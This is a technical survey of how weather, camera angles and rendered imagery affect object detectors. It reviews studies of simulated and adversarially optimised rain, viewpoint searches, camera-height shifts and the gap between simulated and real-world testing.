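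People preferred the network's images even though they contained mistakes, such as the reflection of a pole that wasn't there. In a follow-up survey, respondents said that wetness and falling rain were the main signs of real rain. The network's images convey wetness, while the physically simulated images convey falling rain. Physical simulation has an advantage for measuring a detector's limits because the tester can set the amount of rain.

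### Recent detectors in real weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them without further training on real bad-weather images from another dataset, ACDC. The table gives each detector's mAP@50 in clear weather and the percentage it lost in each condition.

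| Detector | Clear mAP@50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was by far the worst condition and fog appeared harmless, but these averages give equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the figures for cars are much more reliable. The losses on cars were also much smaller. At night, YOLO11m lost 22% on cars, 78% on buses and 91% on trucks. In rain, it lost 6% on cars and 52% on buses.

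The near-zero losses in fog are also misleading. YOLO11m lost 10% on people, but its score for buses rose, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. The clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, so differences in cameras, roads and traffic affect every figure. DETR's score of 0.28 in clear weather suggests it was poorly trained, so its large losses may not apply to well-trained versions.

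Simulated weather can produce a very different ranking. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), detection of an unpainted vehicle scored 92 at noon, 92 at night and 94 in rain, and only fog lowered the score, to 79. The two studies used different detectors and objects, but the simulated night may also have been too bright, or the simulated fog denser than the fog in ACDC.

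### Does training on simulated rain help?

Detectors can also learn from simulated weather. Halder and colleagues further trained a Faster R-CNN on rainy images, increasing the rainfall from 25 to 100 mm/h. Starting directly with rainy images had failed. On real rainy images from nuScenes, the detector's score rose from 10.1 to 11.6, a relative gain of 15%. Its score on clear images also rose, from 19.5 to 20.1.

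Tremblay and colleagues repeated this with YOLOv2 and compared the three kinds of simulated rain. They also tried cleaning the rain from each image before detection. These are the mAP scores on real images:

| Detector | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Trained on physical rain | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| Trained on the network's rain | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Trained on the combination | 30.6 | 19.7 |
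| No extra training, rain removed first | 32.6 | 18.3 |

People found the physically simulated rain the least realistic and the rain generated by the network the most realistic, but training on the physically simulated rain helped almost twice as much. How realistic an image looks to people is therefore a poor guide to its value for training.

Training on simulated rain recovered at most 3.4 of the 16.2 points the detector had lost in real rain, or about a fifth. In simulated rain of 200 mm/h, the same kind of training raised the score from 20.4 to 31.0, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The detector evidently learned to handle rain streaks, but the real images contained drops on the lens and dim light instead.

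Even the 3.4 points may overstate the benefit of training on rain. The comparison doesn't include a detector given the same amount of extra training on clear images, and the rainy test set covers only 15 scenes. The paper also gives lower baseline scores in another table, 24.7 in clear weather and 11.1 in rain, without explaining the difference.

### Rain optimised against a detector

In all these experiments, the drops fall at random. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, instead search for the rain that does the most damage. Their white-box attack on Faster R-CNN works as follows:

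1. It scatters bright dots over up to 0.5% of the pixels.
2. It shifts the dots in small steps in one direction and adds up the copies, which turns each dot into a streak.
3. It adds the streaks to the photograph and runs the detector.
4. It traces the loss back to the dots, the direction and the brightness along each streak, and adjusts them.

The attack repeats the last three steps 20 times and keeps the most harmful image. Limits on the number of dots, the movement and the brightness keep the result looking like rain. The researchers optimised the rain against a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, then tested the same images on Faster R-CNNs with other backbones. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.7 on KITTI and COCO.

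| Backbone | KITTI, clean | KITTI, optimised rain | COCO, clean | COCO, optimised rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (attacked directly) | 74.6 | 5.6 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet | 72.3 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 15.4 | 52.4 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.1 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4 | 18.2 | 56.8 | 19.7 |

The optimised rain cut the detector's score by 92% on KITTI, compared with 12–30% for random rain of 200 mm/h in the Halder study. It also did slightly more damage than two pixel-noise attacks. It transferred well across backbones, but every model tested was a Faster R-CNN, so the results don't show whether it would also fool a YOLO or DETR detector.

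The main weakness is that the detector experiments don't compare optimised rain with random rain of the same intensity. Zhai and colleagues made that comparison only on image classifiers, matching the area that the streaks covered. Ordinary rain fooled the attacked classifier on 45.5% of images and optimised rain on 98.6%. On three other classifiers, ordinary rain succeeded on 42–44% and optimised rain on 50–63%. Ordinary rain would therefore have caused most of the failures on those classifiers. Matching the area doesn't ensure equal brightness, so some of optimised rain's remaining advantage may come from brighter streaks.

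On detectors, optimisation probably explains much of the gap between 92% and 12–30%, because the gap is so large. But the two studies simulated rain differently, so only a test with the same renderer, detector and images can measure how much of the gap is due to optimisation. The painted-car attacks have the same problem, because random noise or the weather alone sometimes hid the object.

### Snowflakes placed in 3D

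Zhai and colleagues draw rain streaks on top of the photograph without using distances, so a drop can't pass behind a bus. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) put the weather into the 3D scene. They attack models that estimate optical flow, which is how each pixel moves between two video frames. They didn't attack a detector, but the method could be adapted to one.

The attack scatters about 3,000 particles through the scene and gives each a position, a movement, a colour and a transparency. A differentiable renderer draws the particles in both frames, blurs them and hides those behind objects. The particles fade gradually as they pass behind an edge, which keeps the gradients useful. The search then adjusts the particles until the model outputs no movement. A penalty discourages large shifts in position, but it is weaker for distant particles because their shifts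 are less visible.

This study does include the random control. Randomly placed particles changed the motion estimated by RAFT, one of the models, by 3.8 pixels on average, and optimised ones changed it by 8.3. For FlowNet2, an older model, the figures were 10.2 and 14.2. Random particles therefore had nearly half the effect of optimised ones on RAFT and almost three quarters on FlowNet2.

Training on random snow also protected RAFT against optimised snow. When half of the training images in one stage contained random snow, the damage from optimised snow fell from 9.9 pixels to 3.8, and accuracy on ordinary images improved slightly. Detectors might benefit in the same way, without the need to generate attacks during training, but none of these studies tested this.

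Schmalfuss and colleagues also reviewed earlier weather attacks. Three targeted detectors: the one by Zhai and colleagues, another that used rain, and a third that used rain and snow. All three altered single images without accounting for the 3D scene. None of the fog attacks in the review targeted a detector.

### Could optimised weather occur?

Nobody can arrange the raindrops in a storm, and Schmalfuss and colleagues say their attack is not a real-world threat. They present it as a test of worst-case weather. That test may be too pessimistic, because the search controls thousands of particles separately. In an image of 1,000 × 500 pixels, the rain attack can place up to 2,500 streaks and adjust the brightness along each one, which makes it close to a pixel attack that looks like rain.

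Such an arrangement would also be short-lived. At 30 frames per second, a drop falling at 10 m/s moves 33 cm between frames, so the next image contains a different pattern of drops. A driving system that combines several frames could probably recover from one missed detection.

Zhai and colleagues tried to recreate their optimised rain outdoors, with a watering can for the drops and an electric fan for the wind. They matched its amount and direction but couldn't control the brightness of the streaks. The water fooled Faster R-CNN in the scene they show. But they don't report a trial with a different amount or direction of water, so any spray in front of the camera might have had the same effect.

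A more realistic search would optimise only properties that weather really has, such as rainfall rate, wind, drop size and visibility, and leave the position of each drop to chance:

w* = argmax E[L(f(R(w, z)), y)], over all allowed w

Here w is the small set of weather settings, z is a random arrangement of drops, and E is the average over many arrangements. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT) with the roles reversed, because the search chooses the conditions rather than the paint. If a detector fails on average in 60 mm/h rain with a strong side wind, the failure can happen in a real storm. The tester should draw new arrangements to confirm the failure and compare the result with other settings of the same intensity.

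The allowed settings also need physical limits. Drops should have realistic sizes and fall at the right speed for their size. They should pass behind nearer objects, move consistently from frame to frame, and be no brighter than the surrounding light allows. Fog should follow the formula relating haze to distance and vary smoothly, because a search that can set the haze separately for each pixel could erase a pedestrian. Rain and fog should stay thin enough for a person to see the object.

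With so few settings, random sampling or CMA-ES would be enough to search them. The main obstacle has been rendering time. Tremblay and colleagues' unoptimised software took about 125 seconds on one processor core to simulate and draw 100 mm/h rain on one image, so 1,000 trials would take about 35 hours. *WeatherCity* draws about 26 frames per second on a graphics card and could render 1,000 trials in about 40 seconds once the scene is ready, but its developers would first have to link its particle counts to actual rainfall rates.

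## What do unusual camera angles and object orientations do to detectors?

Unlike fog and rain, a higher camera or a crash changes the outline of a bus, sometimes into one that training photographs rarely contain. Classifiers fail on most such views. There is less evidence on detectors, and the best of it concerns camera height. Moving a car's camera up or down by about 70 cm can make a detector badly misjudge where other vehicles are, although the detector still finds most of them.

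### Turning the camera or turning the object

When a renderer draws a bus on a road, a point X on the bus is at C·O·X relative to the camera, where O places the bus in the scene and C converts scene positions into positions relative to the camera. A point Y on the road is at C·Y. The outline of the bus depends only on the product C·O, so turning the bus 30° one way gives the same outline as moving the camera 30° around it the other way. The rest of the image can still differ, because the view of the road changes only when the camera moves, and the sun, which is fixed in the scene, lights different panels only when the bus turns.

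Turning a camera upside down rotates the whole scene, as rotating a photograph does, but a crash can overturn a truck and leave the rest of the scene upright. The road is still at the bottom of the picture, daylight falls on the truck's underside, and its roof rests on the tarmac, perhaps crushed or hidden behind another vehicle.

*Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data-Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) simulates camera movement in driving photographs by moving the scene instead. The method estimates the distance of every pixel, turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured points, and then tilts, rolls or shifts the whole cloud together with the true positions of the objects. The new images serve as extra training data. A single photograph doesn't show the surfaces hidden behind a vehicle, so the method presumably works best for small movements.

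### How few degrees are enough?

Alcorn and colleagues measured how far an object has to move or rotate before a classifier mislabels it. For each of their 30 objects, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They then changed one of the six pose parameters at a time to 100 random values, keeping the other five fixed. Yaw turns a bus on the spot, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The table gives medians.

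| What changed | Share of changes that broke the label | Smallest change that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% in the area of the object's box |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The starting poses for these figures came from the random search, so many were already unusual, and the classifier may have been close to failing on them. The figures therefore don't imply that tipping an ordinary upright bus by 8° will fool the classifier.

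The median of 3.09% correct across all random poses mostly reflects objects tilted far from upright. The search drew all three angles uniformly, so only about 0.5% of its poses had the object within 10° of upright, and about 4% within 30°. The same classifier was right 83% of the time on ordinary upright views.

Distance varied too, and small objects are harder to recognise, but a side experiment suggests that orientation matters more. The researchers ran the same random search on balls, which look much the same from every side. The error rate was 4–5% for three footballs, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. The mistakes were often reasonable, such as "golf ball".

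They also compared bright, medium and dark lighting and found that accuracy typically differed by at most 2.29 percentage points. They took this as a sign that light matters little, but accuracy was already near 3%, so it had hardly any room to fall.

### Which of these poses occur on a road?

A car's camera views other vehicles from every yaw angle, but usually within a few degrees of level. Hills add some pitch. A 15% slope tips a vehicle by 8.5°, about the change that made the classifier mislabel objects. A camera 6 m up a pole looks down at a car 10 m away at roughly 30°, and a drone can look straight down. Vehicles very close to a camera extend beyond the edge of the picture. Crashes can leave vehicles on their sides or roofs, a roll of 90° or 180°.

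Most of the other random poses, such as a bus standing on its front end, almost never occur, yet they dominate an average taken over all poses. A useful road test would sample upright vehicles at all yaw angles and realistic camera heights, and test crash poses separately.

### ViewFool

Alcorn and colleagues needed a ready-made 3D model of each object. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, instead reconstruct a real object from photographs and search for camera positions that fool a classifier:

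1. They photograph the object from about 100 positions and fit a neural radiance field, which can then draw it from new positions.
2. They start with a bell-shaped distribution over six camera numbers, three for rotation and three for position.
3. They draw 50 viewpoints from it, render the object from each one and record the classifier's loss.
4. They move and reshape the distribution towards viewpoints with a high loss, and repeat the last two steps 100 times.

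The search maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p(v))

Here v is a viewpoint, p(v) is the distribution over viewpoints, and H is its entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out. The weight λ sets how much the entropy counts in the search.

Suppose a classifier fails badly on a bus viewed from between 40° and 40.5°, and slightly less badly between 60° and 80°. A search for the single worst point would pick the narrow range, and a photographer who was 1° off would miss it. The entropy term favours the wide range, so a camera aimed at 70° can be almost 10° off and still capture a failure. A failure over a wide range is also less likely to come from a flaw in the reconstruction, because a smudge that fools the classifier from one angle is unlikely to do so over 20°.

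In tests on 100 synthetic objects, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the typical spread in yaw from 4.6° to 21.6°. The success rate across the distribution fell only from 92% to 89%. These are the error rates of two classifiers with λ at 0.01:

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs used for the reconstruction | 19% | 21% |
| Random | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the distribution found | 89% | 82% |
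| Centre of the distribution, reconstructed object | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, original object | 91% | 88% |

Random viewpoints within the allowed range fooled the classifiers about half the time, so the search accounts for only part of the success. The range was wide enough to include views of objects from below or upside down. With the camera's position fixed and each rotation limited to a quarter of its range, the search still fooled ResNet-50 on 79% of objects.

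For the physical trial, the researchers reconstructed eight objects from phone photographs, filmed each one near its worst viewpoint and tested 100 frames per object. ResNet-50 failed on 81–100% of the frames for seven objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a keyboard. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame, which is consistent with the results for balls. The trial included no frames from random viewpoints, so it can't show how much the viewpoint search raised the failure rate.

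The method took about 6.5 hours to reconstruct each object and 4.5 hours to search it on one graphics card, and all the experiments together took about 500 GPU-days. Testing every new model this way would take a lot of computing time, so the team published 10,000 of the rendered images as a benchmark, ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70–80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large vision transformer, was 49.85%. Training against pixel noise didn't help much.

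Neither the search nor the benchmark involved a detector.

### Searching for a detector's bad angles

The *SADA* search attacked a detector, YOLOv3, by varying camera distance and angle, light direction and the object's appearance. Hamdi and colleagues counted a failure when the detector's confidence in the true class was 0.3 or lower. On average across 12 classes, random settings fooled the detector 45.7% of the time, and settings generated by the search fooled it 80.5% of the time. The increase varied a lot by class. The failure rate rose from 13.3% to 65.8% for bicycles and from 73.8% to 100% for trucks.

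For most objects, the worst views were from above the front or above the rear. Cameras mounted on poles often film traffic from these directions. The search changed the light and the camera together, so the results don't show how many failures the angle alone would have caused.

### Views from above

Real images from drones and poles combine unusual camera angles with other difficulties. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), Cascade R-CNN scores 50% lower on the drone dataset VisDrone than on ground-level datasets, and Faster R-CNN scores 30% lower on TinyPersons. A person in a drone image may be only a few pixels tall, so these drops reflect size as well as angle.

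Studies that separate camera height from tilt give mixed results. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compared detectors on drone images taken from 30, 60 and 100 m, with the camera tilted at 30° or pointing straight down. Scores generally fell with altitude, but the detectors consistently did better when the camera pointed straight down, probably because objects hide one another less from that angle.

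*Why Domain Matters* (2026) found the opposite under water, where detection was better from the front than from above. Much of the gap arose because the views from above included only 32 scallops, which the detector detected especially poorly. Precision was up to about five points lower on rotated images. The training set had a fairly even mix of upright and rotated images, which probably kept the drop small.

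A higher camera can also make a detector place objects less accurately without making it miss more of them. For *WildBox* (2026), drones filmed African wildlife from about 3 to 80 m up. Recall for 2D boxes did not fall with altitude, but the 3D positions became less accurate, with a correlation of −0.66 across 13 flights.

*TDBench* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could identify whether an object was present in CARLA simulator images taken from altitudes of 5 to 150 m. Accuracy peaked at 5 m for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 m for cars, and 15 m for trucks and buses, then generally declined. Larger objects evidently remain recognisable from higher up, but the test did not require the models to draw boxes, as object detectors do.

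### A camera on a different vehicle

Manufacturers may want to use the same detector on cars, vans and delivery robots, whose cameras sit at different heights. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how camera height affects detectors that estimate an object's 3D box from a single image. The detectors were trained on 25,000 CARLA images taken from car height, then tested on images taken from up to 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher. The table gives average precision for one of them, GUP Net, counting a 3D box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.7.

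| Camera height | Trained at car height | Trained at the test height | Trained at car height with *CHARM3R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m lower | 9.5 | 71.0 | 19.5 |
| Car height | 53.8 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| 0.76 m higher | 7.2 | 62.3 | 27.3 |

The second column of scores is the key control. Detectors trained at the other heights did very well at those heights, so the original detector had trouble because it had never learned from those views, not because they are inherently harder. A second detector, DEVIANT, showed the same pattern.

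Most of the loss in accuracy came from misjudged distance. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object at distance z down the picture by f·ΔH/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, raising the camera by 0.76 m moves a car 20 m away down by 38 pixels. Objects lower in the training images were nearer, so the detector underestimates the car's distance.

GUP Net underestimated distance by an average of 0.63 m with the raised camera and overestimated it by 0.53 m with the lowered one. Overestimates are more dangerous because the car may brake too late. For a detected car 4 m long, a shift of 0.63 m along its length reduces the IoU to about 0.73 even if the rest of the box is perfect, which leaves little room for other errors at a threshold of 0.7. This explains why the score collapsed at that threshold but fell only from 76.5 to 41.0 at 0.5.

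The researchers then replaced the numbers in each predicted box with the true ones, without adding any vehicles the detector had missed. With the raised camera, the score rose from 7.2 to 82.3, close to the 85.2 that the same correction gave at car height. GUP Net was therefore still finding nearly as many vehicles as at car height but putting them in the wrong place. A test that scored only 2D boxes could have missed this error.

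*CHARM3R* adds a second distance estimate, f·H/(v − v₀), where f is the camera's focal length, H is its height above the road, v is the pixel row where the vehicle meets the road, and v₀ is the row of the horizon. In the tests, this estimate was too long when the camera was raised and too short when it was lowered. The detector's own estimate erred in the opposite direction, so averaging the two cancelled much of the error.

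Kumar and colleagues' proof that the second estimate must err in this way is flawed, because it drops one term containing the height change and keeps another. With both terms, the formula is exact on a flat road, so the errors more likely arise because the network misjudges where the vehicle touches the ground. Averaging brought the mean error close to zero, but large errors in opposite directions can still cancel in the mean, and the score with the raised camera reached only 27.3.

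A detector can lose accuracy even when its camera is mounted correctly, if the software assumes the wrong camera height. In *MonoMIP* (2026), a 10 cm error in the assumed height lowered a 3D detector's average precision for cars on KITTI by about 2–3 points.

The evidence on camera tilt is less direct. Hamdi and colleagues searched over camera height, camera pitch and weather for settings that would make a driving system fail in the CARLA simulator. The system, which turned images directly into steering, failed at driving straight 8% of the time with random settings and every time with settings from the search. It was very sensitive to small changes in camera height and pitch and least sensitive to weather. Because it had no separate detector, the result only suggests how camera tilt might affect one.

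### Overturned and partly hidden vehicles

A detector is most likely to encounter extreme orientations in crash scenes, but the evidence from real footage is mainly examples. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) shows frames in which CenterNet, DETR, DiffusionDet and YOLOv5s all missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in a distorted posture. Some of the detectors also labelled cars and buses as trucks. These examples show that such failures occur, but they give no failure rate and don't test overturned vehicles separately.

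The best figure for overturned vehicles is still YOLOv3's 75.5% failure rate on poses that had already fooled a classifier, but many of those poses would never occur in a crash. A better test would render the same truck upright, on its side and on its roof, on the same road and at the same size in the image.

Detectors also have trouble with objects that are only partly visible. On the Waymo driving dataset, *MonoMIP*'s remaining errors at a strict IoU threshold were concentrated among nearby vehicles, which the edge of the image often cuts off. When only half a bus is visible, the detector has to estimate its length, and a small error can push the box's IoU below the threshold.

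### What happens in the features

Many recent vision systems use features from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad sets of images. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how much the features of nine such models changed when the camera moved slightly. For each view, they averaged the differences between its features and those of neighbouring views, and called the 3% of views with the highest averages unstable.

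Some unstable views are accidental because the camera happens to line up with the object and hides its shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. Others show the object clearly but from an unusual side. On renderings of household products, CLIP, which matches images with text, had the correct name among its first five guesses for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual ones and 3% of accidental ones. On real videos of common objects, its first guess was right for 79% of stable views, 68% of unusual ones and 48% of accidental ones.

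The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately between models (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the sets of unusual views hardly overlapped (0.12). A tester therefore can't rely on a list of difficult views from another model. Accidental views need separate treatment, because even a perfect detector can't recover a shape that the image doesn't show.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found the same weakness in newer models. They typically segmented objects less well as the camera moved away from the reference views, even DINOv3, one of the steadier models. This result is about the models' features, and a detector trained on top of them might compensate for some of the loss.

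### Training on unusual views

The obvious fix is to add difficult poses to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified renderings of each of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the improvement mostly did not carry over to objects missing from the added training data.

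The researchers suggest two reasons. All the added images had the same grey background, which could have helped the network separate them from ordinary photographs. With only 30 objects to tell apart, the network could also have relied on colours or small details and ignored shape. The researchers expected that using more 3D objects would help, but they had too few to test this.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* used 1,000 objects in 100 classes, with nine objects per class for training and one for testing. Its method, VIAT, alternates between searching for viewpoints that fool the classifier and training the classifier on images from them. These viewpoints often form several separate regions, so the search fits up to 15 bell curves per object. The regions are similar within a class, so VIAT sometimes reuses one object's viewpoints for another object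 in the same class. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the test objects when they are seen from viewpoints that the search found.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| With added renderings from common views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| With added renderings from random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Unlike the earlier pose training, the gains from this training carried over to new objects, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Training on random views alone gave about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16. Random views are a sensible first step because they need no search.

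The gains were much smaller on real images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and poses. On real videos of five kinds of object, it rose by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Many of the video frames show ordinary views, which leaves less room for improvement, but the classifier may also have learned features specific to the renderings.

VIAT's most impressive result is on ImageNet-V+, a larger benchmark of 100,000 images, where a ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT scored 75.5% and the best of 40 other models scored 29.4%. This is also its least reliable result, because the benchmark apparently shows the same 1,000 objects, and VIAT would have trained on 900 of them. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) adds tests of vision-language models and a method for certifying robustness to viewpoint changes,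 but it still concerns recognition without bounding boxes.

For 3D detectors, training on images from the camera height used in deployment worked far better than correcting the distance estimates afterwards. A manufacturer moving a detector from a car to a van could therefore render training scenes from the van's camera height, although this has been shown only with training and test images that both came from the CARLA simulator.

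## Does a failure in simulation mean a failure in the real world?

Most of the failures described so far occurred in rendered images. A renderer gets some things wrong, such as the shine of a metal panel, and a detector may react to those mistakes rather than to the scene. The difference between a model's behaviour on rendered images and on photographs of the same scene is called the reality gap. Experiments with classifiers suggest that most simulated failures recur with real objects. For detectors, the evidence is mainly average scores, which drop by a sixth to a half when renders replace photographs.

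### False alarms and missed failures

A detector can fail in a simulated scene but work in the real one, or pass in simulation and then fail in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) calls the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence. A false alarm wastes engineers' time on a flaw in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because the detector goes into use with an undiscovered weakness.

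Both errors can be common even when average accuracy matches perfectly. Suppose a tester photographs 100 street scenes with a bus, renders the same 100 scenes and runs the detector on both sets. The counts are invented:

| | Bus found in photograph | Bus missed in photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Bus found in render | 65 | 15 |
| Bus missed in render | 15 | 5 |

The simulation matches the detector's average accuracy but predicts individual failures poorly. The detector finds 80 of the 100 buses in the renders and 80 in the photographs, but 15 of the 20 simulated failures are false alarms, and the simulation fails to predict 15 of the 20 real failures. Render and photograph agree in 70% of scenes, and unrelated results would agree in 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A much better simulator could have the same averages, with 78 buses found in both images, 18 missed in both, and only two errors of each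 kind.

Worst-case search can make simulation-only failures more common, because it will select a shading flaw if the flaw degrades detection more than any real pose does.

Few researchers publish the counts needed for such a table. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. Of these, 132 compared simulated and real results directly, but only 8 studies reported how often the system passed, failed or disengaged.

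### Rendered poses beside photographs

Alcorn and colleagues used the classifier Inception-v3 to compare their renders with photographs. They found photographs of real objects online, erased each object with photo-editing software, and rendered a matching 3D model in the same pose on the remaining background. They made 56 pairs of images from 17 objects, including particular car models. The classifier's top prediction was the same for both images in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%).

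That figure measures agreement between labels rather than agreement about failures, so two different wrong labels count as a mismatch even though the classifier failed both times. The shared background may also have made the labels more alike. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%.

In a second comparison, the researchers collected 150 photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, five for each of their 30 main objects, and rendered matching images. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. When the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the classifier labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, so the simulation missed nearly half of those failures. The researchers concluded that their 3D objects were easier to recognise than the real ones.

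The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks because Inception-v3 failed on nearly all random poses of a typical object, so it would probably have failed on even a poor render of an odd pose. The ordinary-looking photographs are the harder test, and the renders carried some information there. The classifier failed on about 55% of them, compared with 17% of the upright views in the researchers' initial check, although that check used a plain background.

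Because the classifier had failed on all 150 photographs, this comparison could reveal real failures that the simulation missed, but not simulated failures that wouldn't occur in reality. The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles and found frames that the classifier mislabelled. Such failures therefore occur with real objects, but these videos can't be used to estimate what share of simulated failures would recur in the real world.

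### Rebuilding simulated scenes with real objects

To measure false alarms, a tester has to start from the simulation. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) did this in *3DB*, using a ResNet-18 classifier and a 3D model of a real studio room. For each of several household objects, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They then placed the real object in the real room, used a phone app to match its position to the render, and photographed it.

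The classifier's result, right or wrong, was the same in simulation and in the real world in 85% of cases. Half of the chosen scenes were simulated failures, so unrelated results would have agreed only 50% of the time. This makes the 85% much stronger evidence than the 98.3% for unusual poses. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for a hammer and a drill, and the researchers suspect that their renders of metal were less accurate.

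Even at this rate, a simulation could miss many failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated scenes fail and 900 pass, and both kinds of result hold in the real world 85% of the time. Then 85 of the scenes that failed in simulation would also fail in the real world, but so would 135 of the scenes that passed. The true rate of agreement may be higher, since some disagreements probably came from small errors in placing the objects. The physical trial also covered only one room and one classifier. The *3DB* software can test detectors, but Leclerc and colleagues didn't repeat the trial with one.

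### Moving an attack to another renderer

Trying a second renderer takes much less work than rebuilding scenes. *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021) altered the textures of ten household objects to fool two classifiers. Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues optimised the textures in PyTorch3D, a simple differentiable renderer, and then moved the objects to the Unity game engine. The table shows the average share of correct answers that the attack removed, over 60 views of each object. The ranges cover three limits on how much the colours could change.

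| Classifier | PyTorch3D | Unity |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 97–98% | 59–64% |
| Inception-v3 | 89–99% | 31–38% |

The classifiers stayed the same, so the attack weakened because of the change of renderer, including the file conversion. PyTorch3D used only surface colour and a simple lighting model, while Unity also simulates how rough or metallic a material is. Allowing colour changes ten times as large barely helped the attack in Unity, and Inception-v3 recognised one object slightly better with the altered texture than without it. The experiment had no random textures for comparison, so some of the remaining effect may not come from the optimisation. The altered objects in *MeshAdv* were also less effective in a second renderer.

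A texture attack depends on fine colour detail, which different renderers shade differently. Failures caused by pose probably carry over better from one renderer to another, because the outline of an overturned bus is the same in any accurate renderer. However, Meloni and colleagues tested only textures.

### Detectors on matched streets

The best recent evidence on detectors comes from rebuilding recorded drives. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, used a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the streets, for two urban districts in South Korea. They replaced each recorded vehicle with a similar 3D model and rendered what the car's cameras would have captured. They also ran the renders through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make them look like photographs. Three 3D detectors trained on real images from the same districts then processed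 each version. These are their mAP scores:

| Detector | Photographs | Renders | Renders after diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors' scores on the plain renders were 48–58% of their scores on photographs, rising to 59–69% after diffusion. PETR led DETR3D by 7 points on photographs but trailed it slightly on the most realistic renders, so someone choosing between them from the simulated scores could have picked the wrong one.

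Part of the drop comes from how the predictions were scored. Lim and colleagues compared every prediction with the boxes of the real vehicles, but the corners of the substitute vehicles were 0.57 m away from the real ones on average, so a detector could draw a perfect box around a rendered car and still lose credit. The substitutes were in the same places before and after diffusion, so the gain of 4–7 points presumably came from their better appearance.

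Diffusion improved the images much more by a standard measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance, which fell from 101 to 13. This distance measures how much two sets of images differ. Yet the detectors still scored far lower on these images than on photographs, so it is necessary to run the detector on matched images even when the realism score is good.

### Streets reconstructed from recordings

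Neural reconstruction builds the scene from the recording itself, so it doesn't need substitute vehicles. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 3D Gaussian splatting in *AETHER*. They repaired the renders with a neural network trained on pairs of flawed renders and real images, and they tested the detection parts of two driving systems, UniAD and VAD.

| Images | UniAD mAP | VAD mAP |
|---|---|---|
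| Photographs | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Reconstruction, original camera path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Reconstruction, 3 m to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

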